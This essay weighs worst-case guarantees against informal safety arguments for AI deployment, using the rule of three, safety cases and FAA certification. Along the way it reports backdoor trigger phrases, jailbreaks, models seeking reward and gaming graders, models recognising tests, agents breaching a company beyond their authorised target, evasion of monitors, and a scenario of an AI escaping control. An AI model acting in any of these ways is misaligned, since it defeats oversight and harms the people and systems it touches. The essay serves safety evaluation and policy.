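# Worst-case mechanistic guarantees or informal engineering arguments: what evidence should decide whether an AI system is deployed?

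## What exactly is in dispute?

A deployment decision is a decision to release an AI system, widen access to it, restrict it or withhold it. Whoever makes it has to judge whether the evidence for the system's safety is good enough, and people who work on AI safety disagree about what "good enough" should mean. Some think a sufficiently capable system needs something close to a proof, based on an understanding of how the system works inside, that it cannot fail in certain ways whatever anyone types into it. Others point out that airlines and hospitals use dangerous products every day based on tests, statistics, careful process and expert judgement, and think the same kinds of evidence can justify deploying AI.

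The question is harder for AI than for most software because nobody directly programs the behaviour of a modern AI system. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a neural network, a program whose output depends on billions of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers step by step until the network scores well on its training examples. Developers can run the trained network as often as they like, but they cannot read it the way a programmer reads source code.

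### A model that has passed its tests

Suppose a developer has finished a model that will answer questions from the public. Its staff want to rule out a particular failure, such as the model giving detailed instructions for making a toxic gas. They have asked the model 100,000 test questions and found no failure. Should the developer release it?

That depends on what the developer wants to claim. An average-case claim is about how often the system fails over the operational distribution, the mix of inputs it will meet in real use. A worst-case guarantee is a claim that a stated failure cannot occur, or stays within a stated bound, for every input in a stated set. The set includes inputs chosen by an adversary, meaning a person or program that searches for the inputs on which the system fails. Write D for the operational distribution and S for the stated set:

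- Average case: for x drawn at random from D, the probability that the model fails on x is at most ε.
- Worst case: for every x in S, the model does not fail on x.

A model can meet the average-case condition with a very small ε and still fail every time on some x in S, as long as D rarely produces that x.

Either claim needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. "Gives no help with toxic gases" is not precise enough, because an ordinary chemistry lesson helps a little, and someone has to decide how much help counts as failure. A tester who marks 100,000 answers and a mathematician who proves a theorem both depend on that threshold, and if it is badly chosen, both results suffer.

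### What the clean record establishes

Suppose the model fails on a fraction p of the questions it will meet, and the testers drew their n test questions independently from that same mix. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. Statisticians conventionally discard any value of p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives solves

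(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three, which says that after n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The rule has a long history in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for n above 30, where it is a close approximation (at n = 30 the rule gives 10% and the exact bound is 9.5%). A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can exclude only death rates above about 3%.

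For the developer, n is 100,000 and the bound is 3 in 100,000. That looks small until one multiplies it by the traffic. If the public sends 10 million questions a day, a rate of 3 in 100,000 means 300 failures a day. The true number may well be zero; the tests cannot tell zero from 300. The same arithmetic for other test runs, at the same traffic:

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the bound still allows |
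|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 3 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

A rate of 300 failures a day is probably tolerable if the failure is a wrong train time, but not if it is usable instructions for a weapon.

The rule requires independent trials with only two possible outcomes and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from the textbook *Statistics for Business*. A developer can meet these conditions fairly well by sampling from real traffic, provided that next month's questions resemble last month's, but an adversary breaks the condition of constant probability outright.

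### A phrase that random testing will not find

Suppose the same model has a hidden defect: whenever a message contains one particular string of six unrelated words, the model drops all its restrictions and answers anything. Someone may have slipped doctored examples into the training data, or the defect may be an accident of training. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁴ possible six-word strings. Even if each of the 100,000 test questions contained a random six-word string, the chance that any of them hit the trigger would be about 1 in 10¹⁹. The testers will therefore almost certainly see the same results whether or not the trigger exists, even if they run a thousand times as many tests.

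The bound of 3 in 100,000 is still correct, because the defective model fails on far less than that share of ordinary questions. But a person who learns the phrase can type it into every message, and the model will then fail every time. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only over the distribution that was sampled, and this person's messages no longer come from that distribution, so the clean run gives no information about how often the model will fail for them.

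Instead of sampling inputs, testers can search for failures as an adversary would, which is called red-teaming. This helps, but the formula does not apply to the results. A red team's attempts are not independent draws from a fixed mix of inputs, so 10,000 failed attacks do not yield a bound of 3 in 10,000 on any failure rate. The value of these attacks as evidence depends on how the red team's effort and skill compare with those of the people who will attack the released system. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, treat this as a central difficulty. Users may collectively put more effort into finding jailbreaks (inputs that bypass a model's restrictions) than the evaluators did, and some catastrophic inputs may be too rare to appear in evaluation but still appear in use.

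### Does looking inside the model help?

So far the testers have only behavioural evidence, which comes from running the system and recording what it does. Mechanistic evidence comes from the model's internal computation, and most of it is produced by the field of mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the practice of producing explanations of neural networks that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable. Mechanistic evidence is attractive in the trigger case because an engineer who understood the mechanism behind the model's refusals might see that a certain string disables it, without having to guess the string.

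In the spring of 2025, researchers openly disagreed about how far the field could deliver on this. In March, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, a technique meant to separate a network's internal activity into features a person can name. A month later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes both events and supports the doubters.

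In *Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability*, a short list of doubts posted on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Betley wrote that interpretability results have so far had an "exists" quantifier, and that safety might need "all". A researcher can take a statement about horses and show that a horse feature is active inside the model, but safety may require a method that decides, for any statement, whether it is about horses. Betley compared this to the gap between knowing that one substance causes cancer and being able to tell whether an arbitrary substance does. The same problem affects the common hope that researchers will find a "deception feature" and use it to catch a lying model, since nobody has explained how they would know that they had found it. Betley called the list a rough brain dump and admitted to little direct experience in the field.

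Betley's "all" applies to a tool, but it can support a worst-case guarantee about a system. A detector that caught deception on every input would provide such a guarantee for any system that halts when the detector fires. If the detector has only worked on the examples researchers tried, it provides evidence much closer to the 100,000 clean tests, and an adversary can search for inputs it misses. One confirmed case of serious deception is an "exists" result, which may be enough for a developer to withhold a model, whereas releasing one seems to require an "all" result.

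One reply came from a contributor to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for keeping very capable AI systems safe. This commenter agreed that interpretability would not yield guarantees, and argued that no other method would either, because neural networks are far too complex. Developers therefore need plans that do not depend on guarantees. Another commenter argued that guarantees covering all cases are nice to have but unnecessary, since medicine and economics have done well without them. This person wrote that nobody really knows how most drugs work, and that only a 20-year study could soundly refute the claim that a drug will mysteriously kill people after 20 years, yet regulators approve drugs in less time than that.

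Someone who believes that guarantees are necessary can accept the DeepMind contributor's premise that they are unattainable and conclude that the developer should withhold the model. Only the comparison with medicine bears on whether guarantees are necessary, and its strength depends on how closely an AI system resembles a drug. One difference is that people search for inputs that make a chatbot misbehave, whereas nobody searches a drug's possible patients for the one it will kill. The commenter's remark that people have not mysteriously dropped dead yet is an inference from a clean record, which bounds only the rate of harms that have had time to appear.

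The disagreement was over whether a system can be deployed without guarantees. Nobody in the exchange claimed that interpretability could currently supply them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued for deciding without them. He called for "a portfolio of different things", each adding some confidence that a system is safe.

### Safety cases

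A decision-maker needs to be able to examine such a portfolio in some form. An informal safety argument uses tests, statistics, process records and expert judgement to support the claim that a failure is unlikely, without proving it impossible. The term "safety case" is more specific and means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The practice began in the British nuclear industry, where a plant's operator has to make the argument and the regulator has to judge it. Clymer and colleagues, who adapted the idea to AI, count six British industries that use it.

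In Clymer and colleagues' version, the developer writes the safety case and an evaluator, such as a regulator or an industry committee, assesses it. The case covers everything that goes into service, which they call the macrosystem: the models, the ordinary software around them and the people who review flagged outputs. It applies to a stated setting and a stated period, the deployment window, after which someone has to assess it again. The developer lists the outcomes it must avoid, justifies its assumptions about the setting, breaks the macrosystem into parts, and argues that the parts will not produce any of those outcomes, alone or in combination. It may argue that the model is incapable of the harm, that controls such as monitoring would prevent the harm, or that the model reliably behaves as intended. For systems too complex for people to assess, Clymer and colleagues foresee a further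 kind of argument, which relies on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers.

The whole argument has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during the window is below a threshold, for which they give 0.1% as an example. Random testing can supply only a small part of the evidence for this. If a single bad answer were enough to cause a catastrophe, and the system answered N questions during the window, the failure rate per question would have to stay below about 0.001/N. By the rule of three, establishing that from clean tests alone would take about 3,000N tests, or 3,000 for every question the system receives in that period. Other parts of the argument have to supply the rest, for instance evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge or that a catastrophe would take much more than one bad answer.

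Clymer and colleagues cite an objection from Nancy Leveson, a system safety specialist, that safety cases often leave out important threats and that evaluators may not notice the gap. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern after he investigated the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, and proposed "risk cases" that would direct attention to how a system might fail. Clymer and colleagues would have independent experts write a risk case alongside each safety case, so that the evaluator sees both.

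A safety case can also contain a proof. One of its claims could rest on formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program or network meets a written specification, while the others rest on test results and expert judgement. So the choice between a proof and an informal argument may come up separately for each claim.

### Strength, evidence and audience

People arguing over deployment often conflate three questions that have separate answers: how strong the claim must be, what kind of evidence supports it, and who must be convinced.

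The demand for "worst-case mechanistic guarantees" specifies both how strong a claim must be and what kind of evidence must support it, but neither requirement implies the other. Behavioural evidence can establish a worst-case guarantee when the set of inputs is small. For example, a component that accepts a 16-bit number has 65,536 possible inputs, and a tester can run them all. A chatbot has far too many possible inputs for this, which is why the trigger phrase stays hidden. Mechanistic evidence can also support a claim that is only average-case, as when an analyst uses a network's internals to estimate how often it will fail. Betley complained that the mechanistic evidence to date mostly concerns particular examples, which makes it weaker than people tend to assume from the word "mechanistic".

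It matters who must be convinced, because people differ in what they can check. The developer's staff know how hard their red team tried and which awkward results they explained away. A regulator reading the safety case has to take much of that on trust, and the public has to trust the regulator as well. An expert's judgement persuades only those who have reason to trust the expert, while anyone with a proof checker can verify a formal proof without trusting its author. They must still agree that the specification describes the harm in question and that the network in the proof is the one the developer deployed.

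## Why might AI need worst-case coverage when other technologies do not?

Regulators approve drugs and aircraft without a worst-case guarantee, so anyone who wants one for AI has to explain what makes AI different. Four explanations are common. People deliberately search for inputs that make AI systems fail, training favours whatever passes the developer's checks, some models can tell a test from real use, and a failure of a very capable system might leave nobody able to repair it.

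In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris listed several reasons for reasoning about the worst case that he thought his colleagues often confused. One is that something is optimizing against you. If ten clever people check a hostile AI's plans for hidden traps, the AI will probably find a trap that they miss. Even if only a tiny share of possible plans are harmful, the AI is looking for exactly those. Shlegeris thinks it is right in that situation to look for systems that one can strongly argue are infallible.

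A different reason is that a process with no hostile aim is picking from mostly bad options. His example is gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training. If half the models it might produce were safe, the developer would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The risk in this case depends on how common dangerous models are, not on whether any exist.

Researchers sometimes assume the worst case only as a way of choosing a research problem. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works under easier ones. An AI researcher can sensibly make worst-case assumptions for the same reason, without believing that developers must rule out the worst case before they release anything.

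### Users who search for failures

The argument from adversaries is that some users look for inputs on which the system fails, and once they find one, they can repeat it and pass it on. As the trigger phrase example showed, a low failure rate over the operational distribution does not protect against these users, so the developer needs a claim about every input they can reach.

That phrase was an extreme case, but persistence alone can defeat a system with a more ordinary weakness. Suppose each attempt to get a forbidden answer succeeds independently with probability q. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1 in 1,000, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and someone who makes 5,000 has a chance above 99%. Real attackers probably do better, because they learn from each refusal.

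Developers have started to measure robustness in these terms. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its most capable broadly released model, scores the model by how many attempts an attacker gets. The model succeeds at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

The main reply is that budgets are limited when the model runs on the developer's own computers. The developer can decide who gets access, slow down or suspend accounts, and monitor what people do. Before releasing Astra in September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that a group of testers would get its advanced cybersecurity capabilities first, and that monitoring could stop potentially unauthorized activity. However, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that models of Astra's class could evade some of its monitors under adversarial conditions. Its evidence comes largely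 from tests in which the model was told to try to evade them.

Limits on access can let a developer bound total harm without making a claim about every input. Suppose 2,000 people try to make a chatbot write fraudulent emails, and reviewers close each account after about five successes. The total is then about 10,000 emails, whatever inputs the fraudsters use. The developer still has to show that the reviewers are that quick and that fraudsters cannot easily open new accounts, but it can do that with ordinary evidence.

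Detecting attackers and limiting their attempts works against email fraud because 10,000 fraudulent emails do a bearable amount of harm. It does not work for usable weapon instructions, where one success may be too many. It also fails when the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network), because attackers can then run the model unmonitored on their own machines. The argument from adversaries therefore supports requiring a proof, or something nearly as strong, when one success would be intolerable and the developer cannot limit the number of attempts. Even then, it may be easier to show that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. In most other cases, better evidence about attackers' budgets and the speed of detection would be enough.

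### Training against the checks

Paul Christiano made the fullest recent case for worrying about optimization pressure in *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), when he returned to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do. Most current systems go through reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's outputs and training reinforces whatever scores well. When developers notice bad behaviour, they build situations that penalize it and train on those, hoping to get a model that behaves well. Christiano thinks they may instead get a model that still pursues reward and has become better at avoiding penalties, and that evidence from the last few years has made this outcome look more likely.

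The argument about evidence runs as follows:

- A check is evidence of safety only to the extent that unsafe models fail it more often than safe ones.
- Training selects models that pass the checks, whether or not they are safe, and so do researchers who adjust their methods until the results look right.
- Once developers have trained against a check, a pass is therefore weak evidence of safety.

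Passing a check is weak evidence that a model is safe if training has taught unsafe models to pass it too, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or to be a reward-seeker, meaning a model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward. A safe model passes a certain check 99% of the time and a reward-seeker passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model is safe rises from 50% to 83%. If training has instead taught reward-seekers to pass 98% of the time, a pass leaves the probability at about 50%. Passing ten independent checks of the same kind would raise it only to about 53%.

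*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to study whether real models resemble the reward-seeker in this example. Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and at OpenAI took two copies of the same model and trained them further on invented documents. One copy read that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The "grader gap" is the rate at which the first copy writes compact loops minus the rate at which the second copy does. A model that follows the grader has a large positive gap, one that follows the other authority has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero.

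They applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run that trained for capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In another experiment, the documents described graders that rewarded either honesty or finishing the task by any means. What the model read about the grader affected its honesty far more in the late version than in the early one. To check the method, they also applied it to a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to exploit its scoring. The grader gap was 86 points for that model and 33 for the unmodified one.

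These results come mainly from a single run at one company, before safety training, and they rely on beliefs that the researchers implanted. They show that reinforcement learning can produce the disposition Christiano describes, but not how common it is in released models. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model and an aligned one can look identical when their behavior is being graded, so a good score on an alignment test no longer distinguishes them.

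A model can pass a safety test even if the underlying problem remains. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during the summer of 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the break-in, found the drop discouraging. In remarks that the publication Transformer quoted in September 2026, he compared it to "whack-a-mole", in which developers remove specific misbehaviours and leave the underlying drives in place. One would expect a 0% rate whether Greenblatt is right or OpenAI has fixed the problem. OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability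 across settings.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a similar ambiguity. "Metagaming" is a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it, rather than about the task. One test gives a model a strong incentive to falsify log entries. Late in o3's capabilities training, the model misbehaved in 95.2% of samples and metagamed in 54.9%. The deployed version misbehaved in 0.7% and metagamed in 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to put its metagaming into words, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell which.

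Shlegeris's distinction is the best reply to this argument. Gradient descent is not an adversary, so the developer needs to know how often training produces reward-seekers. Christiano agrees that it is unclear whether scaling up current training would lead models to seek reward robustly. But the reply applies only to the training procedure. If training produces a capable model that aims to pass the checks, that model is optimizing against the developer, and Shlegeris thinks that blocking some of its strategies while leaving others open achieves very little.

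Neither point requires a proof. Developers need checks that they never use in training, such as tests built afterwards, experiments like the one with invented documents, or mechanistic evidence. Mechanistic evidence also becomes less reliable if developers train against it, since the model may learn to avoid detection. A proof would hold up better against training, because training cannot make a false theorem true, but training could still favour models that satisfy a badly written specification without being safe.

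### Models that recognize a test

A developer who tests a model assumes that it will behave in use as it did in the test. If the model can tell testing from use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently in each, then test results can be misleading no matter how many tests the developer runs. These two conditions need separate evidence, because a model might recognize a test without changing its behavior.

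The evidence for the first premise is fairly strong. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models read 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answer questions about which kind each one was. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

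Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat this as an upper bound on what the models would notice unprompted. That bound assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The real conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any developer's traffic. Even a score of 0.89 leaves many mistakes, so a model that misbehaved only when it judged that it was not being tested would sometimes misbehave during a test.

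Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that o3 would sometimes remark in its reasoning, unprompted, that a scenario looked like a test of alignment. During a capabilities-focused part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which its reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. That part of training included no alignment scenarios, and the share stayed at zero on capability tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who describe the result, add that the model did not get significantly better at distinguishing real transcripts from tests when asked. So training may have made o3 more inclined to consider whether it was being tested without improving its ability to tell.

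Other developers have seen similar changes. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that stated awareness of being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during training. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness as significant and notes that the model does not always express it in words.

Counting how often models write that they are being tested probably misses some of their awareness of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal activity of six openly available models with their written answers. In every model, a simple linear measurement at the best-performing layer distinguished test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. But a judge model detected no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal measurement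 also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test. It may partly reflect differences in style, since the test prompts and the real ones came from different collections.

The second premise, that models act on the difference, has some experimental support. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarizes experiments in which explicit reasoning about a test reduced a model's covert misbehaviour, and removing that reasoning could increase it. But awareness does not reliably produce good behaviour. As o3's reasoning about oversight grew during its capabilities training, its rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose in many of the alignment tests.

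The bias can also run the other way, because a model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may break the rules on the assumption that no harm will result. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra wrote malicious code and invented false identities in a simulated environment, but cautioned that the model often considered whether the environment was simulated. Transformer reports this caveat and also that, in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

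*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a LessWrong post, re-examines the transcripts that Schoen and Nitishinskaya published and disputes their reading of them.

A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model recognizes a fraction *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only *n*(1 − *a*) of *n* clean tests are then informative, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/(*n*(1 − *a*)) on the failure rate in use. With 100,000 clean tests and *a* = 80%, the bound rises from 3 in 100,000 to 15 in 100,000. With *a* = 99%, it is 3 in 1,000, the same as for 1,000 clean tests that the model did not recognize. This calculation assumes that the unrecognized tests are representative of real use and that the developer knows *a*, which it can only estimate.

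Some outside evaluators have already concluded that a model's good behaviour in tests can be weak evidence of alignment if the model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research wrote that, given Astra's higher rates of evaluation awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment in either direction. Heidari and colleagues mention an evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model for the same reason. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness in that model, and that this makes some verdicts overconfident but does not show that the model is unsafe.

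The argument from recognition shows only that developers need better evidence. They can build tests from real tasks, measure how often models recognize them, and use evidence that does not depend on behaviour. They can also release a model to a small group of users and monitor what happens, since real use contains no test for the model to recognize. However, a model's good behaviour may depend on whether it expects to be monitored, a problem that Schoen and Nitishinskaya regard as more general than evaluation awareness. The results of a monitored release would then hold only while the monitoring continued.

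### Failures that nobody can undo

When an airliner crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers change the design. According to the argument from irreversibility, people can learn from failures this way only if they remain in control afterward, and some AI failures could remove that control. If so, the safeguards against those failures have to work before anyone has seen them fail. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the task as ensuring that an AI's motivations carry over safely to new situations "on the first safety-critical try".

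Christiano describes how a powerful reward-seeker could eventually escape human control so that it could cheat without a penalty. The developer would try to detect the problem, regain control and retrain the model, so a model that avoids penalties would have a reason to prevent detection and keep people from regaining control. Christiano thinks that very powerful and widely deployed systems could probably do both permanently. He sees only a difference in capability between a model that hacks a company for reward and one that tries to take over a government.

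He guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control "break down" before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In reply to a commenter, he explained that by this he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He sorts most current research into three groups and expects the methods within each to fail together:

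- Some researchers study how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations, but capable models may learn to game training however developers set it up.
- Others build monitoring and controls, which will stop working once people cannot recognize malicious behaviour even when someone points it out to them.
- A third group tries to detect misalignment, and may succeed without having any good remedy for what it finds.

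He expects that even a good effort to slow development would gain months or years rather than decades, so he wants work on alternatives to begin now.

Christiano's 20–30% is a personal guess, and he gives no calculation for it. One commenter thought it odd to talk of methods continuing to work when, by Christiano's own account, they do not align today's systems, and doubted that any current technique could be scaled up to superhuman AI. Christiano replied that existing systems will not take over, and that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do. He also thinks it fairly likely that AI takes over even though existing methods could have worked, because developers implement them badly. So on his view, much of the risk could come from ordinary carelessness, which a proof about the model would not necessarily prevent.

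The obvious reply to the argument from irreversibility is that developers can recover from most AI failures. A company can withdraw a hosted model that gives bad medical advice and compensate the people it harmed. Even after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could investigate, tighten its controls and build a new test. Such incidents also give some warning of worse ones. Christiano accepts that these incidents reveal the problem, but he doubts that watching methods fail will teach anyone how to replace them.

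Irreversibility by itself also requires only that the total probability of failure be very low across every occasion on which someone takes the risk, not that a developer rule out failure on every input. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% limit on the probability of catastrophe in one deployment window. After 50 independent windows at that limit, the cumulative probability is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or almost 5%. Regulators would need to set the limit for the whole series, and the developer would need strong evidence at each step, but in principle a well-supported estimate could meet the requirement, just as a proof could.

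The case for a proof is strongest when the harm would be irreversible and there is an adversary. If an AI system is itself searching for a way around its safeguards, and one success would end human control, then both conditions from the argument about users apply, because one success is intolerable and nobody can reliably limit the attempts. Even here, Christiano wants explanations good enough to predict how a model will behave in situations that developers cannot sample, rather than formal proofs.

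Another commenter doubted that understanding the model's computation would be enough. Whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on what that person meant, what they would have accepted and who else the action affects, and the model's weights don't contain this information. A proof that an AI system will never take over would need a specification of "taking over", which people would have to write themselves because the mathematics would not provide it.

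## How does civil aviation certify an airliner without proving it safe?

In the United States, a manufacturer must satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new airliner design meets its safety rules before airlines can put it into service. For the aircraft's systems, such as the flight controls and the electrical supply, the main rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which requires that a failure that would kill several people be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular 25.1309-1B, describes one acceptable way of showing this, and manufacturers may propose others.

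### Severity sets the limit

The manufacturer's engineers go through each function the aircraft must perform and ask what would happen if that function failed or worked incorrectly. Each bad state they find is a "failure condition", such as both pilots' displays showing a false altitude. They classify each condition by its effects on the aircraft, crew and passengers, and the class sets how often the condition is allowed to occur.

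| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or a little more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
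| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

These probabilities are averages over all the hours that every aircraft of the type will fly, and the FAA treats them as orders of magnitude. It may accept a calculated figure up to three times the catastrophic limit, because data on component failure rates are seldom precise enough to support a finer distinction.

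The class of a failure condition also determines how much evidence the engineers need. A documented look at the design and installation is usually enough for a minor condition, and a good service record on similar equipment may be enough for a major one. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed analysis that combines calculation with judgement, but the FAA may accept judgement alone if the system is very simple and of a familiar kind. Engineers also rely on judgement to list the failure conditions, and any condition they don't think of goes unanalysed.

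### No single failure may be catastrophic

For catastrophic conditions, the FAA also requires engineers to assume that any one component can fail on any flight, however improbable the failure, and to show that the aircraft would survive. A part that fails once in a trillion hours still needs some backup if its failure alone would bring the aircraft down. The main exception is a failure so implausible that any experienced person would agree it will not happen, and the manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue for that exception.

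This comes close to a worst-case guarantee over the set of single failures. Engineers cover that set by reasoning from the design, without waiting to see what breaks in flight. They can do this because an aircraft has a finite list of parts, and its designers know what each part is for and what it connects to. Nobody has a list that explains the billions of numbers in a language model this way.

The rule also covers groups of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If two pumps draw on the same power supply, the loss of that supply counts as one failure. The rule does not cover deliberate attack. The FAA expects engineers to allow for outside events such as lightning, ice and bird strikes, but it excludes sabotage from these events, and the industry has separate standards for security. So when a manufacturer shows that a condition is extremely improbable, it has not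 shown how hard it would be for an adversary to cause it.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to a safety standard that British regulators drew up for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at the time at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. Concorde's systems should therefore cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours.

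That target applied to all the catastrophic conditions added together, and checking the total would have been laborious. The regulators assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982. None of the three inputs is precise, and the figure of 100 catastrophic conditions is an assumption. A modern aircraft with 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would reach three times the original target.

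The limit also allows more risk than "one in a billion" suggests. If all the aircraft of one type fly 10 million hours in total, a single condition at the limit has a 1% chance of ever occurring. With 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes would be one, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. Manufacturers presumably do better than the limit on most conditions. The FAA says the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service. The evidence for the limit therefore comes mostly from the decades of flying since its adoption.

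### A worked fault tree

Engineers often draw a fault tree to compare a design with the limit. They put the catastrophic condition at the top and trace its possible causes downwards until they reach component failures whose rates they know. They multiply the probabilities when several failures must coincide. When any one of several failures would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when these are small.

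The FAA works through an example for a 2.5-hour flight. One route to catastrophe needs two failures, A1 and L1. A1 is an active failure, which takes effect as soon as it happens, and occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. L1 is a latent failure, which stays hidden until someone checks for it. It occurs at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours.

- The chance of A1 during the flight is 10⁻⁷ × 2.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.
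- The chance that L1 is already present is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000 = 4 × 10⁻³.
- The chance of both is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 4 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹.

Six other combinations of active (A) and latent (L) failures lead to the same catastrophe:

| Failures that must coincide | Probability per flight |
|---|---|
| A1 and L1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| A2 and L3 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A4 and L3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A4 and L5 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
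| A2 and A5 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A2, L1 and L2 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A3 and L4 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |

The total is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, just inside the limit.

The design fails anyway, because the FAA applies two more tests to any pair of failures in which one can stay hidden for more than one flight. The chance that the hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and for L1 it is 4 in 1,000. Once the hidden failure has happened, the failures that would then cause the catastrophe must have a combined rate of no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. With L3 present, either A2 or A4 would cause it, and their combined rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The engineers could pass the first test by checking for L1 every 250 hours. To pass the second, they would need more reliable components or a monitor that reveals L3 when it happens. Without these tests,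 a fleet could have an acceptable average risk while some of its aircraft flew for weeks one failure away from catastrophe.

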